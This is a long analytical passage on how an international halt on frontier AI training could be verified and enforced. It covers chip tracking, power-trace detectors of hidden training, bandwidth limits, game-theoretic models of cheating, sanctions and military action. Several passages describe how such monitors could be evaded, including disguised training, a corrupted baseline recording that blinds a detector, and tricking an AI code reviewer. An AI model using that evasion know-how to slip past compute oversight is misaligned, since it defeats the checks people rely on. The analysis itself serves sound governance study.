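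Nuclear law is also an easier case than AI. Governments ran the early weapons programmes and held most of the knowledge, whereas companies and universities around the world already know how to train language models. The draft also goes further than a secrecy rule, because it would forbid the research even if the researchers never shared the results.

Scher and colleagues cite several other American rules that have restricted private research. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid an inventor to publish or even use an invention described in a patent application, and it has issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography. Export rules treat telling a foreigner about a controlled technology as an export that needs a licence. Until 1996 the United States also classed cryptography as a military article, which held back its private development and use. None of these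 rules comes close to an international ban on a large and profitable field, and a patent rule would miss most AI research, which appears in papers and shared code. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 accepted limits on their experiments, but those limits were voluntary.

### Checking that nobody is doing the research

Under the draft, each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers working near the forbidden areas and punished violations. The agency would also give people a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they had made by accident. Because the United States and China would not trust each other's agencies, both countries would interview people who had done restricted research or now worked close to it, and an official from the interviewee's own country could sit in. Inspectors would also track where these people worked, and some high-risk organisations,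 such as former AI companies, would have permanent American and Chinese auditors.

Employment records are useful because, as Barnett argues, a government would find it hard to recruit many leading researchers for a secret project without anybody noticing. The method fails if researchers move to a country that refuses to cooperate. AI researchers who lost their jobs in a halt might need an offer of other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a partial precedent. It gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

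Whistleblowers would have stronger protection than they have under nuclear treaties. Governments could not enforce confidentiality agreements against them, and would offer asylum to them and their families. Scher and colleagues hesitate to add financial rewards, which might look like paying people to betray their country. Scher is personally more favourable to rewards and points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

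Scher considers 28 measures, with three kinds of violator in mind: a secret state project, a known company that mostly obeys the law, and a few determined academics with little money. The table lists some of the measures, with weaknesses taken mainly from his paper.

| Measure | What it might reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | A secret project | Depends on an insider willing to speak |
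| Interviews | Forbidden work by known researchers | People can lie, and polygraphs are unreliable |
| Signed statements from several employees | Forbidden work at a careless company | Ineffective against a highly competent cheat |
| Automatic review of a company's code | New training methods | Someone might trick the reviewing AI or keep code away from it |
| Tests of new models | Unexplained gains in capability | Can only prompt further investigation |
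| Review of training runs on monitored chips | Methods that came from secret research | Cannot cover hidden chips |

He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. For known companies he prefers automatic checks, which could protect trade secrets by reporting only suspected violations. He also values the review of training runs highly, because a secret project that made a discovery on a few hidden chips could not then exploit it in a large monitored data centre. But he is still uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban, and he warns that governments could misuse some of these measures for political repression.

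Secret data centres are the hardest problem, and even small ones could be enough for much of the work. Scher cites a study that found developers had created about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 8 H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Under the MIRI draft, nobody would need to hide such a cluster, because the draft permits 16 H100s, which could do 10²¹ FLOP in about 18 hours.

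However, people who build large models report that many ideas that work well in small experiments fail at scale. A secret team with a small cluster would collect plenty of promising ideas but would need far more chips to learn which of them were good, and that would make it easier to detect. Research restrictions should therefore work better against isolated academics than against a state that has hidden a large data centre.

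### How many people inspectors would have to watch

Interviews are practical only if the number of people is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that it is in the thousands or tens of thousands. They added up the contributors named for six recent models, from GPT-5 to Kimi K2, and got 2,708, which they raised to about 5,000 to allow for other companies. A much smaller group may be essential. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computation needed to develop a frontier model.

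Other ways of counting give very different totals. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, the main hardware companies employ around a million, and millions or tens of millions know the basics of AI. If one team of inspectors can interview two people a day for 200 days a year, interviewing 30,000 researchers once a year would take 75 teams, which is easily affordable. Interviewing five million people would take 12,500 teams.

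The low figure is reasonable for people who could help build a frontier model today. It is much less convincing as a count of people who might find a way to train one more cheaply, because one person with a good idea and a few chips might be enough. Scher and colleagues accept that a handful of researchers with ordinary hardware could work on alternatives to deep learning. The low figure also leaves out most of the people who could do the two forbidden kinds of chip research. For that research, Scher and colleagues suggest watching the manufacturers instead, since a small group could not build a chip factory.

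The number of skilled researchers would also change during a halt lasting decades. Leading researchers would retire, and a ban on teaching forbidden methods would make them harder to replace, so the group might shrink. But 4.8 million people have already taken Andrew Ng's online course in machine learning, and some of them could teach themselves the remaining skills. Inspectors would need a way to add newcomers to their lists, because people they had never heard of would be the most likely to escape them.

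The number of human researchers matters less when AI systems can do research. AI companies already use their models for a growing share of this work, and Scher expects that AI might be doing a substantial part or even all of it by the time an agreement took effect. A government can track human researchers by interviewing their former colleagues and noticing when they change jobs, but these methods don't work on a copied model. Barnett thinks rules aimed at human researchers would then be far less effective, and he advises governments to stop development before such systems exist. Scher does see one advantage, since people have fewer moral and legal objections to constant monitoring of an AI system than of a person.

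He suggests several ways to keep AI from being used for forbidden research. Inspectors could let monitored chips run only approved models, or scan models' inputs and outputs for signs of it. New models might have to use training data that is no more than 5% computer code and score below a set limit on tests of AI research. But nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, since a better prompt or a little more training may bring it out. These rules also wouldn't prevent the use of a capable model already copied onto hidden chips.

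Until AI can do AI research on its own, a secret project needs both skilled people and computing power, and inspectors can look for either. After that, it needs only computing power, so the research ban can be no more effective than the controls on chips.

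## Verifying that chips are not used for banned training

Inspectors would have to find the AI chips that already exist, follow every new chip from the factory to a known building, and check what the owners do with them. Failure at any one of these could undo the others. For example, inspectors could watch every declared data centre perfectly and still miss a hidden one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the measures in eight proposals and found that they focus mostly on chips inspectors already know about. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computation needed for training falls.

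### Finding the chips that already exist

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a site declared to the Coalition Technical Body. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, worked together on a job, or had a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, which is beyond ordinary home internet. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would be over the limit. Each country would also submit a register of its clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and, normally, 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, since somebody might repair them.

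The 120-day deadline conflicts with the draft's timetable. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the smallest only by the second year. A country acting in good faith could therefore be in breach on day 121. Scher and colleagues mention separate deadlines for each size as an alternative, though this would give a country that cheats more time to hide chips. The delay in registering small clusters matters less than it seems because most AI chips are in a few large data centres.

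How easily foreign governments could find a cluster depends mainly on its size. The table combines the judgements of Scher and colleagues with the outward signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. Its times use the draft's assumptions about chip speed. The reporting threshold in the revoked US order was 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Can others find it? | What is visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
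|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | Very large site and power supply | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | Cooling towers or large chiller plant | 1.2 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Hard, especially below this size | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 32 years |

Cooling equipment explains much of the drop in visibility. A cluster of 10,000 chips uses about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a building with a row of them stands out in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level. Electricity records also help, but aluminium smelters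 and cryptocurrency mines draw a similarly large, steady load. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to the smelters to check that they had not been converted into data centres.

These judgements mostly concern buildings that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state that tried hard could hide a cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find more than public research suggests.

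Investigators can also use sales records to search for secret clusters. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count, researchers traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of the remaining chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might stay unaccounted for. The largest secret cluster, if one exists, could then contain at most roughly a million chips. Smuggling makes the records less reliable, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

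A government looking for chips at home can make owners report their clusters, demand sales records, buy up chips and run sting operations against smugglers. But the United States and China would each worry mainly that the other's government was itself hiding chips. To detect this, outsiders must rely on satellites, samples of sales data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds a check borrowed from nuclear inspections, which is to visit a data centre during construction and confirm that it has no hidden rooms.

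A secret cluster of 1,000 chips, which others might never find, could reach the MIRI ceiling in 12 days but would need over three years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Searching for hidden chips would therefore protect fairly well against a secret run of that size, but poorly against one just over the ceiling. The protection would also weaken if research continued. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency used earlier, a job that takes 10,000 chips four months today would, two years from now, take the same chips about two weeks.

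### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to control because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Scher and colleagues think only two or three of its plants support the process used for most AI processors. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins processor and memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

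Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly until it reached a declared data centre. If they could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but both the United States and China would have to approve any sale of manufacturing equipment. The rule on equipment is stricter because a country could join, build up its factories and then leave, and a factory stays useful for much longer than a chip. Phone chips would largely be exempt from these controls, since AI chips can be distinguished by their large memory and specialised circuits.

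Koopmanschap and Barten consider such a system sufficient for now. They think factories for frontier chips will be too large and complex to keep secret in the coming years, and that governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed.

China is the main exception, because an American or Dutch company's sales records show little about the chips China makes for itself. In 2025 Scher and colleagues described an emerging Chinese supply chain that already produced some notable AI chips, and they named Huawei among the makers. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still saw no alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging at comparable scale or yield, which is consistent with Bessent's view that China is probably many years behind. These statements don't include a figure for Chinese output in 2026, and Bessent was defending American policy.

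Even if China's chipmaking is far behind, its factories would need the same inspections as TSMC's, because a cheat could make up for slower chips by using more of them. The extra chips would take more electricity and space, which would make a hidden cluster easier to find but would not remove the danger. The United States would also have to trust inspectors inside Chinese plants, because it could not control production there by withholding a foreign component that China had learned to replace.

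The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 offers a precedent for monitoring factories. It allowed 13 years of inspections at sites that had made or handled the banned missiles. Inspectors at the gates could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry one, but they could not enter the plants or look inside the vehicles themselves. Checks at the gate would not be enough for AI chips, because a chip is small enough to carry by hand and its casing does not reveal how powerful it is. Inspectors would need to count chips on the production line and record who had held each one.

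### Checking what the chips do

Once chips are in a declared building, inspectors have to tell permitted work from banned training, although both use the same basic arithmetic. The MIRI draft first relies on human inspectors, who would have continuing physical access and tamper-proof cameras to show whether anyone moved or altered the chips. If they ordered an owner to switch off a cluster, they would check that it stayed off. Shutdown is the most dependable measure in the system, but it would also stop the services that the halt is meant to allow.

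Inspectors could also read the code, which needs no new technology but exposes the model weights and methods that companies and governments most want to protect. The draft allows more automated checks and less foreign access at sensitive sites such as military data centres. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries may consider this unfair.

#### Limits on connections between chips

A less intrusive check relies on the way large training runs divide their work. Each group of chips processes part of the data and then exchanges gradients, the proposed changes to the weights, with the other groups. A group that only answers users' questions sends and receives text, which takes far less space. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart calculate the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At two bytes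 per weight, the gradients take up about 810 gigabytes. Each batch of training took 6.2 seconds, so a group of 128 chips would have to send and receive

810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB a second.

Answering users takes about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less than training. Newer training methods exchange smaller gradients less often. To allow for them, Scher and Thiergart divide the training figure by 10,000, which leaves 13 megabytes a second. They suggest limiting the connection to 125 kilobytes a second, which would slow training across several groups about a hundredfold. Loading the model at that speed would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch to allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. The limit would hamper models that handle images or video, and future training methods might need even less communication.

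The bandwidth limit would not stop a single group of 128 chips from training a model. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, such a group would reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months and its lower cap on further training of older models in nine days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 25 years. Bandwidth limits are therefore well suited to a ban on the very largest runs. To enforce the MIRI ceiling, inspectors would need either a second kind of check or much smaller groups, which would make large models less efficient to run.

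#### Measuring electricity

Measuring a chip's power use might provide that second check. Training repeatedly updates the model's weights, which inference does not do, and power use dips briefly during each update because the chip spends that time moving data in and out of memory.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on language models absent from its training data. They also tested four ways of disguising training. Even with no examples of a given disguise in its training data, the classifier detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth only 48–88% of the time, but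 adding a rule that checks for a dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

An outside probe has an important advantage over the chip's built-in sensors, because the owner controls the software that reads those sensors and could falsify the results. The built-in sensors also did worse in the hardest case. Gargiulo and Kulp report that, in an earlier test, Rahman and Tajdari averaged 98% accuracy with such sensors but caught the most difficult disguise only 43% of the time.

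Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of training. He recorded the supply current of an H200 GPU doing permitted work and built a detector that flags anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson ran the detector continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

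One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but at that rate a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many chips set off alarms together, as they would in a large training run, but they might then miss small runs. The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that an incomplete recording can cause constant false alarms, which inspectors would notice, whereas a corrupted one can make the detector miss training without any sign of a fault.

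Both tests are good evidence that training leaves a recognisable trace in a chip's electricity use, but much weaker evidence that inspectors could police a data centre. Each test used only one chip, and both chips were the same type. Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and he did not test the detector against an operator who studies it and adapts.

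#### Rerunning declared work

Inspectors could also ask the owner to declare every job, then check the declarations by repeating some of the work. The owner would save copies of the model during training, along with the data and settings. Inspectors would rerun a few short segments of the training and compare the results with the saved copies. They would need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that record a cluster's network traffic as evidence for later checks, but the design is still only schematic.

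A matching result proves that the declared work happened, but the chips could also have done undeclared work. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the verified work and check whether the remaining chip time was enough for a banned run. On the draft's assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of them to rule out such a run. If a cheat spread the run over a year, inspectors would have to account for 99.7% of that year's chip-hours.

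Inspectors may not be able to achieve such precision. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of a job declared at 10²⁵ FLOP that takes 1.5 times as many. With a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, a banned run would use almost a third of the data centre's annual computing capacity and would be far harder to hide in the records of chip use. MIRI's low ceiling gives more protection if everyone obeys it, but it leaves inspectors much less room for error.

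#### Checks built into the hardware

Governments might eventually need fewer inspectors if they could build the checks into the hardware. One design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor beside the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. The processor could count the AI chip's operations, control which other chips it communicates with, or stop it when a licence expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes enclosures that respond to tampering by erasing secret keys or permanently blowing fuses.

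The MIRI draft takes its estimate of two to five years for developing secure on-chip mechanisms from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security. Scher and colleagues did not shorten the estimate in 2025 because they knew of no significant progress since the report. The estimate is based on the assumption that an attacker would face serious consequences if caught, so it may be too optimistic for a state that is ready to leave the agreement anyway. Fitting the mechanisms to existing chips might take another one or two years. A halt that began soon would therefore depend on inspectors, cameras and cables for roughly three to seven years. Both sides would still have to make sure that the other had not put a secret weakness into the new hardware.

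The estimates in the table come from Scher and Thiergart, except the range for on-chip mechanisms, which is the one MIRI adopted. The estimates date from 2024, before the laboratory tests of 2026.

| Check | State of development | Estimated time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips in declared sites | Exists | Under 1 year |
| Switching chips off and confirming it | Exists | Under 1 year |
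| Slow connections between groups of chips | Existing equipment with minor changes | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power use with recorded permitted work | Laboratory prototype on one chip | Under 2 years |
| Rerunning declared work | Research method; needs a trusted data centre | 1–5 years |
| Locating a chip by its response time to distant servers | Needs more secure hardware | 2–4 years |
| Secure on-chip mechanisms | Research and development | 2–5 years |

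### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Rival states have accepted inspections nearly as intrusive as these. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, and the two sides shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights. Scher and colleagues say these precedents show that such measures are practical, but not that they would work for AI.

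The comparison with nuclear arms control is strongest for declared sites, where cameras, seals and resident inspectors could work much as they do in a nuclear plant. It is much weaker for hidden sites, because nuclear material gives off radiation, while a stolen AI chip looks much like any other computer part. START inspectors also had an easier task, because a missile is a weapon whether or not anyone uses it. The same chip can run a permitted model for customers in the morning and train a banned one at night, so inspectors need to know how it is used as well as where it is. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is also roughly constant because it is set by physics, whereas the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls as methods improve.

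The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which the parties could not reliably detect. Negotiators could follow that example and let people keep up to 1,000 unmonitored chips instead of 16. But a cluster of 1,000 chips reaches the MIRI ceiling in 12 days, so negotiators would also have to raise the ceiling or accept that anyone with such a cluster could exceed it.

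## Why states would join, and what would happen to one that broke the ban

Inspectors will miss some cheating, so governments must also have reasons to keep the ban when they could break it. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, models when two rival countries would have such reasons. In Gan's model, a country that catches the other cheating can respond only by restarting its own AI development. The MIRI draft provides for other penalties, from sanctions to military attack.

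### Why a paused leader stays ahead

The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. Once the leader stops, the gap narrows and the follower has less and less to copy.

Suppose the follower is 600 points behind and gains 100 points a month, 20 from its own research and 80 from the leader's ideas. At a steady 100 points a month, it would close the gap in six months. But by the time 300 points remain, diffusion supplies only 40 points a month, and the follower's total speed has fallen to 60. If progress does not otherwise speed up, the time to catch up is

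T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap, a is the monthly gain from the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Here δ is 80/600, or about 13%, so T is about 12 months, twice the original lead.

The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and the 81% share for diffusion is the value at which the full model reproduces them. Gan did not measure any of these figures. In the simple formula, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

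A joint pause can last longer than a pause by the leader alone. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, the longest it can stop without losing its lead. If both pause, the chance is 27% after 12 months and 7% after 24. These figures assume that the first country to build AI better than top experts also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the follower completes its programme instead, the chance of catastrophe is still 79% with a 24-month joint pause.

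### What monitoring is worth

Gan tests whether both countries would keep such an agreement by assigning each a payoff for every outcome. Survival is worth 1, and control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one secretly gets ahead. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to this country |
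|---|---|---|
| It advances while the other pauses | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 20% | 0.6 |

If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so both advance and each gets 1.0.

Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers cheating in time can restart, leaving the cheat with 1.0 instead of 3.2. If p is the chance of discovery in time, a country has no reason to cheat as long as

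2.5 ≥ 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p),

which requires p to be at least 32%.

The countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each than racing, so neither will spend more than that. At the price Gan chose, spending 1.5 buys enough monitoring to discover a continuing violation after 18 months on average. At that rate, the chance of discovery takes 6.9 months to reach 32%, so cooperation works only while a cheat would need at least that long to catch up.

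If the follower started a secret project at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. In the model, however, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries comply, so a project that starts later can work faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Once it drops below 6.9 months, at month 18.9 of the pause, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either country.

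| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
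| The follower has equal computing power and copies nothing | Never |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, which gives both countries more to lose by ending it. The 31.8 months in the second row is close to the end of the planned three-year pause, and a country that started cheating then could not catch up before development was due to restart.

The 18.9 months is not a forecast, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The model also assumes that discoveries are always true, that the leader's own cheating would take 12 months to become decisive, and that being overtaken during the pause is a strategic defeat. The last assumption matters a great deal because, in the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final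 level first. The follower's cheating would therefore not be decisive if only finishing first counted.

In another respect, the model is too lenient for MIRI, which believes that one successful violation could kill everyone. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. To reduce that to 5% at the start of the pause, the two countries would need about 4.5 times as much monitoring as either is willing to buy.

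The threat to restart is also least convincing when the danger is greatest. At the 80% risk of catastrophe assumed in the simulation, the leader would at first do better to keep waiting than to race in response to cheating. Gan finds that the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and that cooperation then works until month 10.4. A government that shared MIRI's fears would need a punishment other than joining the race.

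### Limits on chip production

The catch-up time Gan describes gets shorter because the stock of chips grows. It would stay at 12 months if the stock and research methods did not change. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council may limit chip production but does not have to freeze it.

The limits on chip production matter most if a government openly seizes its own monitored data centres. At the speed the draft assumes, a million H100s could do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 12 days. If the country's stock of chips doubled every six months for three years, the same run would take about four and a half hours. If limits held growth to 10% a year, it would take almost nine days. A real breakout would take longer, since engineers rarely get a new model right in one run, but the comparison shows how much unrestricted production would shorten the time available to respond.

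Production limits can preserve breakout time but add little to it. To stretch the 12 days to about four months, the country would have to scrap nine-tenths of its chips and lose most of the services they provide.

A freeze would also fix each country's share of the world's computing power. China has far less than the United States and would probably demand room to catch up. But in Gan's model, an agreement between more equal rivals leaves less time to respond and needs more monitoring. The concession that persuaded China to join could therefore make the agreement harder to keep.

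Secrecy might help as much as hardware limits. Gan estimates that a follower that would otherwise catch up in 12 months would take 13.5 if its own research speed were cut by a quarter, and 14.9 if diffusion were halved.

### What would bring in other countries

Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could persuade nearly every other country to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, by applying economic pressure. Only members could own or run AI chips and factories that, without supervision, might lead to superintelligence.

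The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made a similar offer: countries that gave up nuclear weapons could share in the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The treaty entered into force in 1970, was extended indefinitely in 1995, and now has 191 parties. It is openly unequal, since five countries may keep their weapons. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would have more power than other members but would have to obey the same limits on training. Other governments might find that easier to accept than the NPT's terms.

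The NPT also shows the limits of near-universal membership. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. A country that stayed out of an AI agreement would at first find it harder to build dangerous AI than those three found it to build nuclear weapons, because few companies can make advanced chips. That obstacle would shrink if better methods let the country build dangerous AI with the chips it already had.

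### Penalties for companies

Many offenders would be companies or individual researchers. Under the MIRI draft, each member would punish those in its own territory, with penalties that fit the offence and are severe enough to deter others. The draft gives no amounts. Scher and colleagues point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which punished unauthorised disclosures with fines and imprisonment. They also suggest that governments consider whether a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence should count as a crime against humanity.

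Fines alone would probably be too weak. Suppose a company expects a banned model to earn it $10 billion and thinks the authorities have a 32% chance of catching it. The fine would have to exceed $31 billion for the expected penalty to outweigh the expected gain. A company that expected superintelligence to make it the richest in history might not be deterred by any fine it could pay. Governments would therefore need to be able to confiscate chips, imprison executives and act before the training run finished.

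Domestic law does not help if the government secretly supports the project. Other countries then need some way to intervene.

### From a complaint to sanctions

A member that suspected another of breaking the ban would first ask it for an explanation. The accused country would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer did not settle the matter, the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection. The accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then foreign officials could watch it and search people and vehicles leaving. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors. Each country could face at most 20 such inspections a year.

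Even if the council decided at once, this process could take six days, and a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s needs only 12 days to reach the MIRI ceiling. Scher and colleagues admit that the deadlines may need to be shorter. A member with credible evidence could ask for an inspection without waiting for an explanation.

A more serious weakness is that the council must agree unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting the United States and China each run a separate verification effort, with access to all the information the Coalition Technical Body holds. Members also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote surveillance,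 and not to hide violations from them. A veto would at least warn the other country that something might be wrong.

If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. Its two founding members, the United States and China, could each veto these penalties as well, so the formal procedure would work mainly against other countries. Each of the two would instead be restrained by fear of what the other might do outside the procedure.

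### Sabotage and military action

Article XII of the MIRI draft authorises "Protective Actions". If there was credible evidence that somebody was building superintelligence or was about to, a member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

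An attack to enforce the ban would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could not serve as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions.

Scher and colleagues defend this article by arguing that some leaders may wrongly think superintelligence would benefit them. Such leaders would not fear the technology, so they would have to be deterred by what other countries would do to stop it. An explicit threat also leaves less room for misunderstanding than an unspoken one, and lets the agreement set limits on the use of force. The precedents they cite include Stuxnet, a cyberattack that destroyed many Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear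 sites in June 2025.

Neither precedent involved an attack on a nuclear-armed country. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, and whether to take that risk depends mostly on how dangerous the project seems. Suppose an attack would certainly stop the project but had a 5% chance of causing a war that killed a billion people, for an expected toll of 50 million. If the project had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the attack would prevent 800 million expected deaths and be worth the risk. If the project's risk were below about 0.6%, the attack would do more harm than good. Governments disagree about the danger by much more than that, so the country under attack might sincerely regard it as aggression and retaliate despite its promise.

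The attacker might also be wrong about the facts. Article XII would let a single country judge the evidence and strike, with the council reviewing the decision only afterwards. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it mistakenly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It would be even easier to misjudge what a data centre is doing. A better rule would require the attacker to show its evidence to the Coalition Technical Body first, unless the dangerous system was only hours away.

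Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could restrain rivals even without a treaty. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the threat of mutual destruction that deters nuclear war. A state that saw a rival trying to dominate the world through AI would disable the project, covertly if possible and by bombing if necessary. Racing would then be pointless, because no state could expect to finish. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI as experts*.

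The threat of sabotage would work best as a deterrent against a huge, visible data centre, and much less well against a hidden cluster or a small team with a more efficient training method, because the rival might not know what to attack. It also gives every government a reason to bury or scatter its data centres, which would make them harder to inspect later. Without an agreed limit, a government also has to guess which of its rival's projects are dangerous. The threat may therefore be more useful as support for a treaty, which defines a violation and provides some of the evidence, than as a replacement for one.

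### When a member leaves

The MIRI draft has no end date, but a member could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to let the other members remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After withdrawing, it could still face attack if it worked on superintelligence.

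These terms respond to the case of North Korea, which left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions even though North Korea was no longer a party to the treaty, but they did not stop the weapons programme. Scher and colleagues accept that this makes withdrawal hard to prevent. They found no ready precedent for making a country give up its equipment as it leaves, and a government that wanted to race ahead with AI would be unlikely to comply.

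If the United States or China left, the agreement would probably collapse. That happened to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which was also meant to last indefinitely. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer keep to the treaty's limits.

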